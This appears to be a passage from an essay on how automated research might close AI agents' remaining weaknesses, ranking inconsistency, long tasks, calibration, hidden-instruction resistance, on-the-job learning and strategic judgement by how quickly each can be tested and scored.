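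One answer is to automate measurement. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using agents first for research that experiments can test, including research on how to evaluate AI. Better evaluation would then make it safer to automate the rest. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. If agents can learn to build good tests, they will be able to reduce more of their own weaknesses. METR's November results suggest that models are only just beginning to build such tests.

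### Which gaps automated research could reach first

Automated research should help soonest with failures that developers can produce on demand and score within minutes. Inconsistency is the best example, because developers can run an agent on the same task twenty times, or reword the task twenty ways, and measure how often the result changes. They can also test whether an agent asks for missing information by removing the information themselves. Code quality needs a reviewer, but a model trained on maintainers' past decisions could provide a rough score. AI companies also want all of these improvements for their own researchers.

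Agents will take longer to improve at long tasks because each attempt takes longer to score. An agent that tests a new method every half hour can try 96 in two days. If a failure appears only after three days of work, the agent can't finish even one trial in those two days. It could run about 120 in a year, one after another. More chips would allow more trials at once, but experiments already compete for chips. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow automated alignment research as well, once failures appear only in work that lasts for days.

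Whether agents will get better at recognizing when they are wrong is less certain. Developers can score this ability by comparing an agent's confidence with its results, but progress so far has been modest. Even if training fixes the problem in programming, the improvement may not carry over to a market analysis, where there may be no result to compare with the agent's confidence. Resistance to hidden instructions is easier to score and should keep improving, although attackers will keep changing their attacks.

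Agents will probably get better at learning on the job in stages. They can already test different ways of keeping and searching notes, so better memory files could come soon. A model that retains what it learns from ordinary work probably requires a new method. Automated research might find one, but testing it properly means following a model through months of feedback or simulating those months convincingly.

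Agents will probably acquire strategic judgement last. Someone training an agent to choose research projects or plan a business may wait a year or more to learn whether one decision was good, and by then other events will have affected the result. Agents can practise on past decisions, but the records rarely show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Faster research could produce better simulations and graders, but researchers would still need real outcomes to check them.
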